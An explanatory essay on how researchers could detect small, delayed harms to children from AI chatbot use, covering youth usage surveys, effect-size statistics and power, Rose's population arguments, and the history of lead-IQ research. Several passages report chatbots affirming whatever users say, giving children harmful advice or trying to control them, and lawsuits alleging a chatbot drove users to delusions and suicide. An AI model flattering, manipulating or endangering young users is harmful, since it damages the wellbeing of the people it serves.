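# Measuring small, delayed harms from AI exposure during developmental windows

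## What is to be measured, and the basic tools

Researchers who study developmental exposures ask how what children encounter while their minds and bodies are still forming affects them later. Much of their method comes from work on lead, on drugs women took in pregnancy and, more recently, on screen time. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now one of these exposures, as children talk to chatbots at ages when they are still learning to write, argue, make friends and manage their moods. This may help some of them, but it may also do harm that is too small to see in any one child and appears only years later.

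A hypothetical girl confides in a chatbot every evening from age 12 to 14, mostly about quarrels with friends, and then loses interest. At 20 she joins a study and scores 96 on a test of social skill, on which the average is 100 and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Without the chatbot she would have scored 98, because she would have taken more of those quarrels to the friends themselves and had more practice. The two-point loss is invented, but it is the kind of effect at issue. Nobody can observe the 98, and a score of 96 is too ordinary to suggest any harm.

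The usual checks on a chatbot would all miss the change in the girl. In a safety test, testers send prompts and grade the replies. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, ran a fairly thorough one in 2026. According to Children of the Digital Age's *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (2026), it held 180 conversations with ten systems, none longer than ten prompts, and graded 1,800 replies on whether they challenged or reinforced hatred. About one in thirty replies from mainstream chatbots were rated high-risk, and harmful replies became more likely as conversations went on. So length matters, and ten prompts is short compared with the girl's 730 evenings. But even a longer test would miss her two-point change, because it would grade only the replies, and the ones she got may all have been kind and sensible. Children of the Digital Age's *When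 Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) describes a very similar case, in which a child keeps asking a chatbot to settle disagreements with friends and comes to rely on it, though no reply contains anything prohibited.

An incident report requires someone to notice that something happened, suspect the chatbot, and tell a person who keeps records. Nothing happened to the girl on any particular day, and she may never have mentioned the chatbot to anyone. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed Americans aged 12 to 21 for the research organisation RAND. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, they report that 63.3% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody. *Talking to machines*, a study by Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026) for Australia's online safety regulator, found that 52% of child users were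 unsure whether the tools they used had a reporting option.

A four-week trial would compare children who use the chatbot with children who do not, but it would cover only 28 of the girl's 730 days. If the harm builds up evenly, the two groups would differ at the end by 28/730 of two points, or 0.08 of a point. If the harm appears only at 16, when friendships get more demanding, they would not differ at all. The researchers would correctly report that they had detected no harm, but a parent would learn almost nothing about age 20. A short trial can also detect an effect that does not last, since mood may dip during the first weeks with a new product, or without a favourite one, and recover by the third month.

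### Why this kind of harm is hard to find

Three features make the harm hard to measure. It is small per person, so ordinary differences between people hide it. It appears only after a delay, called latency, and by then the product has changed and nobody has kept a record of who used it. It is also concentrated at certain ages, so a study of the wrong age group misses it.

Each feature makes the others harder to deal with. If only children who start between 11 and 13 lose the two points, and a team recruits equally from every age between 8 and 17, then three tenths of its sample come from the affected ages and the average effect shrinks to 0.6 of a point. To see the full effect, the team would have to guess the right ages in advance, wait eight years, and then distinguish a two-point difference from the normal spread of scores.

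Acute harm is much easier to see than small, delayed harm. If a chatbot encourages a boy to hurt himself and he does so that night, a parent or coroner can compare the transcript with what happened hours later. One well-documented case can establish that such harm is possible. When Brown University School of Public Health's *One in eight adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* (2025) appeared, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was reportedly facing seven lawsuits alleging that the chatbot had driven users to delusions and suicide. A court has to ask what else was going on in each user's life, but the allegations are definite enough to argue over. Children can also describe such events when an interviewer asks. Among the Australian children who had used AI tools, 6% said that one had given them harmful advice and 13% that one had tried to control them in some way.

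Case reports don't give a rate of harm. Seven lawsuits would suggest a much higher rate among a thousand users than among hundreds of millions. Still, case reports alert people to a possible harm that they can investigate. In the girl's case nothing prompts an investigation, and the only way to find the effect is to compare many people like her with many people unlike her.

### Outcomes, good and bad

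Such a comparison needs an outcome to measure, and researchers have several in view.

The useful measure of learning is what a pupil can do without the tool, since homework marks may rise while unaided skill stays the same. Language matters most for younger children, who learn vocabulary and how to hold a conversation by talking with people. Mood covers depression, anxiety and loneliness, which psychologists usually measure by questionnaire. Social skill includes reading other people and making up after a quarrel. Reliance means that a young person cannot, or will not, manage a task or a feeling without the system. Teenagers raise this concern themselves. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that, among American teenagers who expect AI to be bad for society, about a third gave overreliance or the loss of critical thinking or creativity as a reason.

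AI exposure can also improve each of these outcomes. A patient tutor available at any hour may teach a child more than a crowded classroom does, and a shy child may rehearse a hard conversation before having it. About half of all the teenagers in McClain and colleagues' survey called chatbots at least somewhat helpful for schoolwork, and only 3% said they were of little or no help. There is also a serious case that chatbots can improve mood. AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026) notes that four in ten American teenagers with a major depressive episode in the past year receive no mental health services, so for many the alternative to a chatbot is no help at all. In the RAND survey, 91.7% of those who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot called it somewhat or very helpful, though the researchers warned that chatbots tend to affirm whatever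 the user says, and people like being affirmed.

Feeling helped at 14 and being better off at 20 are different outcomes, and either could occur without the other. Benefits may also be small, delayed and confined to certain ages. A method that can detect only harm, such as a complaints line, will therefore give a one-sided answer even if run carefully. The girl might have scored 94 without the chatbot if her real alternative was two years of talking to no one.

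### How many young people use these systems

Most adolescents in the countries with recent surveys use chatbots. The Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) found that 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 use them. In Britain, *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), from the communications regulator Ofcom, reports 81% among internet users aged 8 to 17. *What UK Teenagers think in 2026* (Forrest, 2026) reports a lower British figure from the polling firm Survation. The last column of the table converts daily use into a share of everyone surveyed, because some pollsters publish it only as a share of chatbot users.

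| Survey | Who and when | What counted as use | Share using | Daily users, share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faverio and Sidoti | US, ages 13–17, autumn 2025 | Uses chatbots | 64% | About 3 in 10 |
| Herbert and colleagues | Australia, ages 10–17, February–March 2026 | Has ever used an AI assistant | 78% | 16% (assistants or companions) |
| Ofcom | UK internet users, ages 8–17, August–September 2026 | Used a chatbot in the past six months | 81% | 28% |
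| Forrest | UK teenagers, 2026 | Currently uses generative AI | 60% | 14% (daily or almost daily) |

The two British surveys come from the same year, but reported daily use is twice as high in one as in the other. They differ in their questions, age ranges and panels, and every figure is self-reported by young people, which is one reason researchers want device logs. Parents' reports are no more reliable. In Pew's survey, about half of parents said their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of teenagers said they did.

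It is not unusual for a child to start using AI chatbots at twelve, although the most popular ones officially require users to be at least 13. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), which draws on data from 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17, reports that 36% of nine-year-olds, 55% of eleven-year-olds and 73% of thirteen-year-olds had used one.

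Young people confide in chatbots less often than they use them for homework, and the estimates vary with the wording of the question. In Pew's survey, 54% of American teenagers had used a chatbot for help with schoolwork and 12% for emotional support or advice. Of the British child users, 9% told Ofcom they used one for company or for someone to talk to. Of the Australian users, 22% had chatted about their feelings or challenges. In November 2025, 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21, or about 8.2 million people, told McBain and colleagues that they had used chatbots for mental health advice, up from roughly one in eight in a similar survey that February and March. *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) reports a figure of nearly 3% among adolescents in England.

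Daily confiders like the girl are a small part of these numbers. AJMC reports that 5.8% of the American advice-seekers asked daily or nearly so. That is about 1.1% of Americans aged 12 to 21, or some 480,000 people, and little is known about them. The estimate rests on roughly eleven of the 1,009 respondents, so the true number could easily be half or double that.

### The basic tools

In a *randomised trial*, researchers assign the exposure by chance. They might toss a coin for each of 200 twelve-year-olds to decide who gets a chatbot. If 40 of the children are lonely, about 20 will end up in each group. The coin toss roughly balances every other trait too, including traits nobody recorded. If the chatbot group then scores 98 on average and the other group scores 100, the gap comes from either the chatbot or chance, and a statistician can calculate how often chance alone would produce a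 gap that large.

A *cohort study* follows the same people over time and compares those with different exposures, without assigning the exposures. It can run for the eight years that the girl's case needs, whereas few families would accept random assignment for that long. Suppose a team follows 1,000 children from age 12, 300 of whom confide in a chatbot daily. At 20, those 300 average 97.5 on the test and the other 700 average 100.

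That gap could be due entirely to *confounding*, in which a third factor influences both exposure and outcome and so produces a misleading association. Suppose lonely children average 94 at age 20 and the rest average 101, whether or not they ever used a chatbot. If 150 of the 300 confiders were lonely beforehand, but only 100 of the 700 others, the averages would be 97.5 and 100 even though the chatbot had no effect. Such confounding is plausible. In the RAND survey, young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health had nearly twice the odds of having asked a chatbot for advice, and Internet Matters' *Me Myself AI* (2025) found that 12% of British child users talked to chatbots because they had no one else to speak with. The team can compare lonely confiders with lonely non-confiders, and in this example the gap would vanish. But this works only for traits that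 someone measured before the confiding began, since loneliness at 14 might be a result of it.

Researchers compare results across different tests using the *standardised effect*, *d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average, and on the girl's test it is 15. A gap of two points therefore gives *d* = 2/15, or about 0.13. The sign of *d* shows which group did better, so it can indicate a benefit or a harm.

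The usual measure for an outcome that a person either has or doesn't have, such as a diagnosis of depression, is the *relative risk*, which is how many times as common the outcome is in one group as in another. If 6 in 100 confiders are depressed at 20 and 4 in 100 of the others are, the relative risk is 1.5, and there are 2 extra cases per 100 confiders. Many studies instead publish an odds ratio, which compares the groups' odds, meaning the number of people with the outcome divided by the number without it. The two measures nearly agree for rare outcomes but differ for common ones. If the rates are 60 in 100 and 40 in 100, the relative risk is still 1.5, but the odds ratio is 2.25. McBain and colleagues found an odds ratio of 3.65 for asking a chatbot for mental health advice, comparing people aged 18 to 21 with those aged 12 to 14. AJMC reported this as "nearly 4 times as likely", which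 overstates the relative risk.

*Correlation*, written *r*, describes how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If hours of chatbot use and test scores correlate at −0.1, children whose use is one standard deviation above average will score, on average, a tenth of a standard deviation below the mean, or 1.5 points if the standard deviation is 15. Squaring the correlation gives the *variance explained*, the share of the differences between people that a factor statistically accounts for. In this example, chatbot use statistically accounts for 0.01, or 1%, of the variance in test scores.

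For two groups of equal size, *d* converts to *r* by the formula *r* = *d*/√(*d*² + 4), so a *d* of 0.2 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.1, or 1% of the variance. A two-point gap like the girl's, with a *d* of 0.13, explains about 0.4% of the variance. The rest comes from other differences among the 20-year-olds and from errors in the test.

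## Why a small average effect can matter, and what it takes to see one

An exposure that accounts for 0.4% of the variance may be too weak to worry about for most individuals. But a small movement of a whole distribution, which epidemiologists call a *population shift*, changes the number of people at its extremes, and in a large population that change can involve many people.

IQ is the usual example. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so on a bell curve about 2.3% of children score below 70, the level at which many American school districts consider remedial help necessary. Suppose an exposure lowers every child's score by three points, a *d* of 0.2. The average falls to 97, so a score of 70 is now 1.8 standard deviations below the average instead of 2, and 3.6% of children score below it. Among 10 million children, that is about 132,000 more children below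 70. Weiss (2011), in *Synthetic Food Colors and Neurobehavioral Hazards*, put the increase at 990,000 for the 76 million children in the United States.

The extra children below 70 are the ones who would otherwise have scored between 70 and 73, and they lost no more points than anyone else. Bellinger (2018), in *Applying methods of the global burden of diseases, injuries, and risk factors*, sees no logic in counting a fall from 73 to 68 as a loss of health but not a fall from 76 to 71. Children in the middle of the distribution lost most of the points, because most children are there.

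The choice of cut-off also affects how alarming the same three-point shift looks. The share of children below 85 rises from 15.9% to 21.2%, a relative risk of 1.3. At 55, the relative risk is 1.9, though only about one extra child in a thousand falls below that cut-off.

The same loss does more damage where scores are already lower. According to *Social Ecology of Children's Vulnerability to Environmental Pollutants*, advantaged communities typically average about 15 IQ points more than disadvantaged ones. A three-point loss pushes another 5.3% of children below 70 in a community that averages 85, compared with 1.3% in a community that averages 100.

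The arithmetic for mood is similar. Suppose 15% of teenagers score above the threshold for depression on a questionnaire, and an exposure raises every exposed teenager's score by a tenth of a standard deviation. About 17.5% of exposed teenagers would then score above the threshold, which is 25,000 more in every million exposed. If half of all teenagers have the exposure, it explains about 0.25% of the variance in mood.

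Both figures are correct. Variance explained compares the exposure with everything else that makes teenagers differ, including genes, family and luck, while the case count compares the exposed teenagers with how they would have been without the exposure. Marmot's *Economic and social determinants of disease* gives an extreme example from a study of British civil servants. Age, smoking and job grade together explained only 7% of the individual variance in lung cancer deaths, because most smokers don't die of lung cancer, but 95% of those deaths were among smokers.

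### Sick individuals and sick populations

The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose gave this argument its general form in 1985. He distinguished the doctor's question of why a particular patient fell ill from the question of why one population has more illness than another, and pointed out that the answers may differ. Blood pressure varied about as much among Kenyan nomads as among London civil servants, and a study within either group might have traced the differences mainly to genes. Such a study would not have explained why high blood pressure was common in London and absent among the nomads. The whole London distribution was higher, so the cause had to be something that acted on nearly everyone there.

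A cause that acts on everyone is hard to find by comparing individuals. Marmot notes that researchers would not identify smoking as a cause of lung cancer in a population where everybody had smoked the same amount. Chatbot use among teenagers is not yet universal, but it is getting closer, and there are fewer comparable non-users each year.

Rose also argued that many people at small risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. In the figures he used, mothers under 30 had the lowest risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, but they had so many babies that they accounted for half the cases. Mothers of 40 and over accounted for 13%. If ordinary chatbot use worsened mood by a *d* of 0.1, and 64% of teenagers used chatbots, as Pew found, there would be about 15,700 extra cases of depression per million teenagers. If the harm were five times as large but fell only on the 1.1%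 who seek advice from a chatbot daily or almost daily, there would be about 1,600.

Rose called one consequence the *prevention paradox*, where a measure can do a population a lot of good while offering little to each person who takes part. In the mood example, removing the exposure would keep about one in 41 exposed teenagers from passing the threshold. The other 40 would give up something they may like for a change in mood they would probably never notice.

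This makes it hard to persuade people to accept preventive measures. It is also a reason for caution, because when each person gains very little, a very small harm can cancel the gain. Rose's example was a World Health Organization trial of a cholesterol-lowering drug that seems to have killed more people than it saved, although it caused fatal complications in only about one user in a thousand each year. *Combating Disease Mongering* criticizes people who adopted Rose's argument for losing sight of these warnings. The warnings also apply to chatbots. If using one improves mood by a *d* of 0.1, it prevents about 22,000 cases of depression per million users, and a restriction would bring those cases back.

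### What the argument assumes

The case counts depend on three assumptions: that the exposure causes the difference, that the whole distribution moves, and that the exposure is common.

If depressed teenagers turn to chatbots more but chatbots don't cause depression, a survey could still show 17.5% of users above the threshold, against 15% of non-users. The 25,000 extra cases per million users would be genuine, but taking the chatbots away would prevent none of them.

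Now suppose the effect is causal but limited to the happier half of teenagers, whose well-being falls by 0.2 standard deviations. The average across all teenagers falls by 0.1, but nobody crosses the threshold because everyone affected started too far from it. The bell-curve calculation would still predict 25,000 new cases.

A real effect does little total harm if few people are exposed. If only 1.1% of teenagers are exposed, a *d* of 0.1 gives about 270 extra cases per million teenagers. *A Strategy for Comparing the Contributions of Environmental Chemicals* found that some chemicals caused more total IQ loss than some major childhood illnesses, and attributed this less to the size of each chemical's effect than to the number of children exposed.

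### Everyone slightly worse, or a few much worse

*Causal quartets* (2023) plots four patterns of individual effects that all average 0.1, so the average alone cannot distinguish them. In one pattern everybody changes by 0.1, while in another a few people change a great deal and the rest hardly at all.

The difference matters most at the severe end. The table compares two versions of the mood example. In one, every exposed teenager gets worse by 0.1 standard deviations. In the other, a random tenth get worse by one standard deviation and the rest are unaffected.

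| Threshold | Cases per million without the exposure | If all worsen by 0.1 | If a tenth worsen by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed by 15% | 150,000 | 174,500 | 183,500 |
| 2 standard deviations above average | 22,800 | 28,700 | 36,300 |
| 3 standard deviations above average | 1,350 | 1,870 | 3,490 |

A uniform harm and one concentrated in a tenth of teenagers are hard to tell apart at the ordinary threshold. At the most severe threshold, the concentrated harm adds about four times as many cases as the uniform one. The remedies also differ, because a concentrated harm calls for finding the affected teenagers, while a uniform one can only be reduced for everybody.

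Weiss's article on food dyes shows how easily a small effect on every child can be confused with a larger effect on some children. A trial at the University of Southampton gave about 300 children from the general population drinks with and without a mixture of dyes and a preservative, and found slightly worse behaviour with the mixture, a *d* of 0.18. The US Food and Drug Administration called this a "rather low magnitude". Weiss, who had testified to the agency's advisory committee that the dyes do affect behaviour, replied with the IQ calculation, in which every child loses three points. But he argues in the same article that only some children react to dyes. If so, the IQ calculation is the wrong model, and the right one would require knowing how many children react and how strongly.

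One kind of data that can help is the whole distribution of outcomes in a randomised trial. *Causal Inference* (2025) defines *quantile treatment effects* as differences between the same percentile of the treated and untreated distributions. These would all be 0.1 if everyone moved equally, but if a tenth of the children moved a lot, the gap would be wider at the distressed end. In a study of lead in children's teeth that Bellinger cites, the more exposed group scored lower along the entire curve, which suggests that the harm was not confined to the weakest children. Percentiles cannot show which children moved, though, because children may change places within the distribution. Comparing percentiles also takes more data than comparing averages. In the example with a random tenth affected, the spread of scores grows by only about 4%, and a trial would need roughly 4,200 children per group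 to detect that.

Researchers can also compare subgroups, if they recorded the relevant trait beforehand. *Longitudinal Changes in Youth Mental Health* followed American children before and during the COVID-19 pandemic and found minimal change in mental health on average. But some children had improved and others had got worse, depending partly on how they were doing beforehand, which the average alone would not have shown.

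The most direct method is to repeatedly give the same child the exposure and take it away again. Weiss describes a trial in which 24 of 54 children reacted every time they swallowed a capsule of yellow dye and not when they swallowed a placebo, with stronger reactions to higher doses. The researchers had screened the children for sensitivity, so the trial doesn't show how many children react in general. This method works for dye because the reaction comes quickly and wears off, but it wouldn't work for a loss of social skill that takes two years to build up and shows at age 20.

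### How many children a study needs

The difference between two group averages varies from sample to sample by chance. *How big a sample do I need?* shows this with simulated studies. With ten people per group, the group that is really better off sometimes has the worse average.

In units of the standard deviation, the typical size of this error is √(2/*n*), where *n* is the number of children per group. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 times the typical error, which happens one time in twenty when there is no effect. *Statistical power* is the chance that a study of a given size detects an effect that is really there. For 80% power the true effect must exceed the significance line by a further 0.84 typical errors, because bad luck drags the result down by more than that one time in five. So *d* must equal 2.8 × √(2/*n*), which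 rearranges to

*n* = 15.7/*d*² per group.

The table sets this beside the number of extra cases at the 15% threshold, assuming that the whole distribution moves.

| Effect (*d*) | Children needed per group | Extra cases per million exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 390 | 51,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 25,000 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 12,000 |
| 0.02 | 39,200 | 4,700 |

Halving the effect halves the number of cases but quadruples the number of children a study needs to detect it. So some effects are large enough to matter to a country but too small for most studies to realistically detect.

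Detecting a two-point loss like that of the girl who confided in a chatbot (*d* = 0.13) would take about 880 children per group if the team recruited only the affected ages. If it recruited every age from 8 to 17, and the average loss shrank to 0.6 of a point, it would need about 9,800 per group. The rule also applies only to groups of equal size. In a cohort study where only 1.1% of the young people have the exposure, detecting a *d* of 0.1 takes about 72,000 participants in total.

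Small studies usually fail to detect small effects, and they overestimate the ones they do detect. With 100 children per group and a true *d* of 0.1, power is about 11%. An observed difference must reach about 0.28 to be significant with that sample, so any significant result in the right direction is at least 2.8 times the true effect.

### Why a bigger sample does not remove bias

More participants reduce the luck in an estimate. They do nothing about *bias*, an error that pushes every sample in the same direction.

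Confounding is one source of bias, as with the lonely children in the cohort example. Suppose a chatbot has no effect on mood, but its users score 0.1 standard deviations worse than non-users because more of them are lonely. A study with 1,570 per group would probably report this as a significant harm. A study with 40,000 per group would almost certainly do so, and would put the effect between about 0.09 and 0.11 when the true effect is zero. Bias can also hide harm. A study would miss a real harm of 0.1 if the users happened to come from families whose children were 0.1 better off for other reasons.

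The team could adjust for loneliness, but if its questionnaire is crude and the adjustment removes only half the bias, a false effect of 0.05 remains. The 6,300-per-group study was designed to find an effect of that size.

In *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022) call this problem "crud", the tendency of everything in a large psychological dataset to correlate at least weakly with everything else. They note that researchers in some fields think these correlations may reach 0.10, which for equal groups is a *d* of 0.2, twice the mood effect. Randomising the exposure removes this confounding, but a trial can still be biased by 0.1 if the most distressed teenagers drop out of one group faster than the other.

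### The argument over small effects in psychology

Psychologists have debated how much weight small effects deserve in general, and the later dispute over screen time is partly about the same question.

Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, argue that small effects should be taken seriously. They object to squaring correlations. In a game where a nickel that lands heads pays five cents and a dime pays ten, the nickel explains 20% of the variance in winnings and the dime 80%, although the dime is worth only twice as much. The unsquared correlations, 0.45 and 0.89, give the right ratio. They also offer familiar comparisons, such as the correlation of about 0.11 between taking antihistamines and relief from a runny nose.

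Their main argument is that small effects can accumulate, as they do in baseball. A hitter's skill correlates at only 0.056 with the result of a single turn at bat, but a regular player bats about 550 times a season. If the turns are independent, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.8 between skill and the season's average, because luck averages out over many turns while skill remains. Social encounters might work the same way, in which case a trait that slightly influences each one would shape a person's reputation within weeks.

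In *Small Effects* (2022), Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow drew on genetics to argue that complex behaviour has very many causes, so any single cause is likely to have a small effect. If journals demand large effects, they will therefore publish inflated ones and overlook those most likely to be real.

The critics agree that nobody should dismiss an effect merely because it is small, but they worry that researchers will assume small effects are important without arguing for it. In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues counted 48 citations of the paper by Götz and colleagues and found that 31 used it to justify the importance of some effect, while none of the citing articles considered any argument against. Effects can grow outside a study, as when one person's changed behaviour influences friends. They can also shrink, as people get used to a stimulus, resist it or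 return to their usual level of happiness. American marriage programmes based on research with middle-class couples were offered to poorer couples at eight sites, where they helped at one, had no apparent effect at six and did harm at one.

Primbs and colleagues add that the genetic analogy is weak, since geneticists have a finite list of genes that they can measure accurately, whereas psychologists rely on less accurate questionnaires. They also reject the popular example of aspirin, whose correlation with avoiding heart attacks is only 0.03 because most people in the sample would never have had one. Bulletproof vests would look useless for the same reason in a sample of people who are never shot at. A trial of a depression treatment enrols depressed people, so this can't explain a small effect there. Their argument is good for treatments but does not apply to surveys of all teenagers, most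 of whom use chatbots for homework and few for comfort. A small average effect in such a survey may well hide a large effect on the teenagers who use chatbots for comfort, so it makes sense to study them separately.

Funder and Ozer concede much of this. They list habituation among the reasons effects may not accumulate, and they warn that small effects are more likely than large ones to be artefacts of the method. The remaining dispute is over who must supply the evidence. Anvari and colleagues argue that anyone who calls an effect important or unimportant should name the mechanisms that would enlarge or reduce it in daily life, so that others can test the claim.

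The baseball argument also applies only to effects on single occasions. The girl's two points are the total after 730 evenings, and multiplying them again would count the same evenings twice. To find out whether a chatbot's effect accumulates, researchers would have to measure the same teenagers several times. If the gap widens between three months and two years, the effect is accumulating. If it narrows, that suggests the teenagers are adapting.

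## How lead's effect on children's intelligence was established

The evidence that a common exposure lowers IQ by a few points in many children who look healthy is strongest for lead. Gathering it took researchers most of a century, and they still have not fully settled the effects of the smallest doses.

The early evidence came from severe poisoning, which doctors could identify without statistics. They recognised lead-paint poisoning in children in the 1890s. *Recent Developments in Low-Level Lead Exposure and Intellectual Impairment in Children* (Koller, Brown and colleagues, 2004) lists headache, confusion and convulsions among its signs, with coma and death at extremely high levels. In the 1960s, according to *The Conquest of Lead Poisoning* (Lanphear, 2007), American hospitals admitted thousands of children a year with lead encephalopathy, a brain disease, and about one in four died.

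Nobody knew how smaller amounts of lead affected children who had no symptoms. In 1943 the neurologist Randolph Byers suggested that undiagnosed lead poisoning explained some children's trouble at school. According to Needleman's *Salem Comes to the National Institutes of Health* (1992), the Lead Industries Association threatened Byers with a million-dollar lawsuit.

### The study of milk teeth

Doctors measure lead in blood, in micrograms per decilitre (μg/dL). The level halves in about 35 days once exposure stops, so a blood test at age seven is a poor measure of how much lead a child swallowed at two. Herbert Needleman, an American paediatrician and child psychiatrist, avoided this problem by measuring lead in milk teeth, which store it and fall out on their own. In 1972 he reported that teeth from inner-city children in Philadelphia held far more lead than teeth from suburban children.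 The averages were 51.1 and 11.1 parts per million, according to The Pump Handle, a public health blog.

Between 1975 and 1978, Herbert Needleman's team collected teeth from first and second graders in Chelsea and Somerville, Massachusetts. *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children* (1979) compared 58 children with high lead levels in their teeth to 100 with low levels. The high-lead children scored about four points lower on an IQ test and did worse on tests of attention and language. None of 39 other variables explained the differences. Teachers rated the classroom behaviour of all 2,146 children whose teeth the team had analysed, and reported more problems in children with more lead in their teeth.

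That gradient is harder to attribute to chance than a single gap between two groups, although confounding can also produce one if poverty rises with lead. The IQ comparison was also small. With groups of 58 and 100 children, a team has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about seven points and would usually miss a three-point gap.

### The attacks on Needleman

The study threatened the makers of leaded petrol, and critics attacked both its methods and its author. The following sequence comes from Needleman's own account, which is partisan. He refused to hand his data to the lead industry. In 1983 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had an advisory committee review the study and asked for reanalyses, which the committee accepted as confirming the link with IQ. In 1990 two psychologists, Claire Ernhart and Sandra Scarr, examined his printouts as witnesses for companies that the government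 was suing over lead pollution in Utah. They complained to the National Institutes of Health, which told his university to investigate.

Education Week (1992) reported Ernhart's charges that Needleman had left out data on about 100 children and had not properly accounted for other influences on intelligence. Needleman replied that a line of computer code, repeated before every analysis, had excluded children with head injuries, earlier lead poisoning or a home language other than English. The code shows that Needleman excluded the children by a rule rather than one by one, but it can't show when he chose the rule.

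A university hearing board unanimously found no evidence of misconduct by Needleman in May 1992, and the federal Office of Research Integrity reached the same verdict in 1994. But Sklaroff (1994) reported in *Health Column* that the office also found he had misrepresented details of his methods and published misplotted graphs, and that it told him to submit corrections to the journals.

The separate question of whether lead lowers IQ depended on other teams finding the same result in other children. Needleman counted more than a dozen replications by 1992.

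### Children followed from birth

Needleman measured tooth lead and ability in children who were already at school, so he could not rule out that slower or less supervised children had swallowed more lead dust. Researchers in several countries therefore recruited babies or pregnant women and took blood samples at intervals for years before giving the children any IQ test.

One of these cohorts began in 1979 in Port Pirie, an Australian town with a lead smelter. McMichael et al. reported in *Environmental Exposure to Lead in Children* that average blood lead there was above 21 μg/dL at 15 and 24 months. Koller and colleagues describe the follow-up at ages 11 to 13, when 375 of the original 723 children remained. For each 2.7-fold rise in lifetime average lead, IQ was 7.4 points lower in girls and 2.6 points lower in boys, though the margin of error for boys included no loss. In Yugoslavia,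 another team compared a smelter town with a town 25 miles away. Lifetime lead exposure explained 4.2% of the variance in IQ at age seven, while home environment, the mother's intelligence and education, and a few other traits together explained about half.

These studies were hard to combine. Koller and colleagues found that teams used different tests even for children of the same age, and that no two studies adjusted for the same set of other influences. Most of the children had blood lead above 10 μg/dL, so the cohorts provided little evidence about lower levels.

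### The pooled analysis of 2005

Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2005) solved part of this problem in *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* by pooling the original records. Seven of the eight such cohorts that had started before 1995 supplied data on a total of 1,333 children: Boston, Cincinnati, Cleveland, Rochester, Mexico City, Port Pirie and Yugoslavia. Needleman was a co-author.

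Most of the children took an IQ test between the ages of about five and seven. The team had decided beforehand to measure exposure with whichever of four blood lead measures best predicted IQ, which turned out to be the level measured closest to the test. They then used a regression to estimate how IQ changed with lead while holding other traits constant. They considered ten such traits, or covariates, and kept four: the mother's IQ, her education, the child's birth weight and a score for how much stimulation the home provided. Adding the other six, which included smoking and drinking in pregnancy, changed the estimate for lead by less than 5%.

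The formula also gave each site its own average score. Port Pirie's children had about three times as much lead in their blood as Rochester's (13.0 μg/dL against 4.0) but scored 21 points higher, because the towns differed in many other ways. Ignoring the differences between sites would have made lead appear to benefit children.

When the team adjusted for the four traits, the estimate for lead shrank from −4.66 to −2.70, so the traits they could measure accounted for about two fifths of the raw association.

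The −2.70 is the change in IQ for each unit of the natural logarithm of blood lead. A straight line fitted the data poorly, since IQ fell steeply at low levels and then more gently, and a logarithm has that shape. The difference in IQ between two children who are alike except for their blood lead, *a* and *b*, is

−2.70 × ln(*b*/*a*).

In the paper's model, the loss in IQ points between two blood lead levels is 2.70 times the natural logarithm of their ratio. A rise from 2.4 to 10 μg/dL therefore corresponds to a loss of 3.9 points, with a further 1.9 points lost from 10 to 20 and 1.1 from 20 to 30. The paper estimates the total loss from 2.4 to 30 μg/dL at 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 9.4). More than half of that loss occurs below 10 μg/dL, the level at which American authorities then became concerned.

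The formula implies that each doubling of a child's lead level lowers IQ by 1.9 points, whether from 5 to 10 or from 15 to 30. This can't hold at very low levels, because a child with almost no lead would then gain 1.9 points every time the remaining amount halved. The curve describes the range that the cohorts covered, and 95% of the children were above 2.4.

The team also analyzed separately the 103 children whose blood lead had never reached 7.5 μg/dL. Their IQ fell by 2.94 points for each extra μg/dL, compared with 0.16 points in the other children. The team concluded that lead does harm below 7.5 μg/dL, and found no sign of a threshold. But 2.94 is probably too high. The main curve has a slope of about 0.9 at 3 μg/dL, and studies of small groups tend to overestimate the effects they detect.

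### Ernhart's objections and the reanalyses

Ernhart, who ran the Cleveland cohort, contributed its data and helped plan the pooled analysis, but took her name off it because she could not accept its conclusions. In a letter to the journal, *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children* (2006), she argued that home environment and parental intelligence are hard to measure, so adjusting for them leaves some confounding. The fall from 4.66 to 2.70 gives her argument some support, because if adjusting for crude measurements removed two fifths of the association, adjusting for better ones might have removed more.

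Her sharpest criticism concerned the 103 children with the least lead. Two thirds of them came from Rochester, where researchers had scored the home environment at age two rather than at the time of the IQ test. She wrote that in this group only one of the four measures of lead was significantly associated with IQ, and that the paper had left out the other three.

In their reply, *Lead and IQ in Children*, Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2006) answered some of this well. With all the omitted traits included, the slope for the 103 children was −2.99 and still significant. Lifetime average lead gave a similar slope that just missed significance. They also said that leaving out Rochester changed the main estimate by less than 3%. The 2005 paper gives the estimate without Rochester as −2.36, a change of 13%, but it also gives the change as 2.6%, so the figure should probably read −2.63. Either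 way, the test covered children at every lead level in the other six cohorts, so it doesn't show how the result for the low-lead group would change without the Rochester children, who made up two thirds of it.

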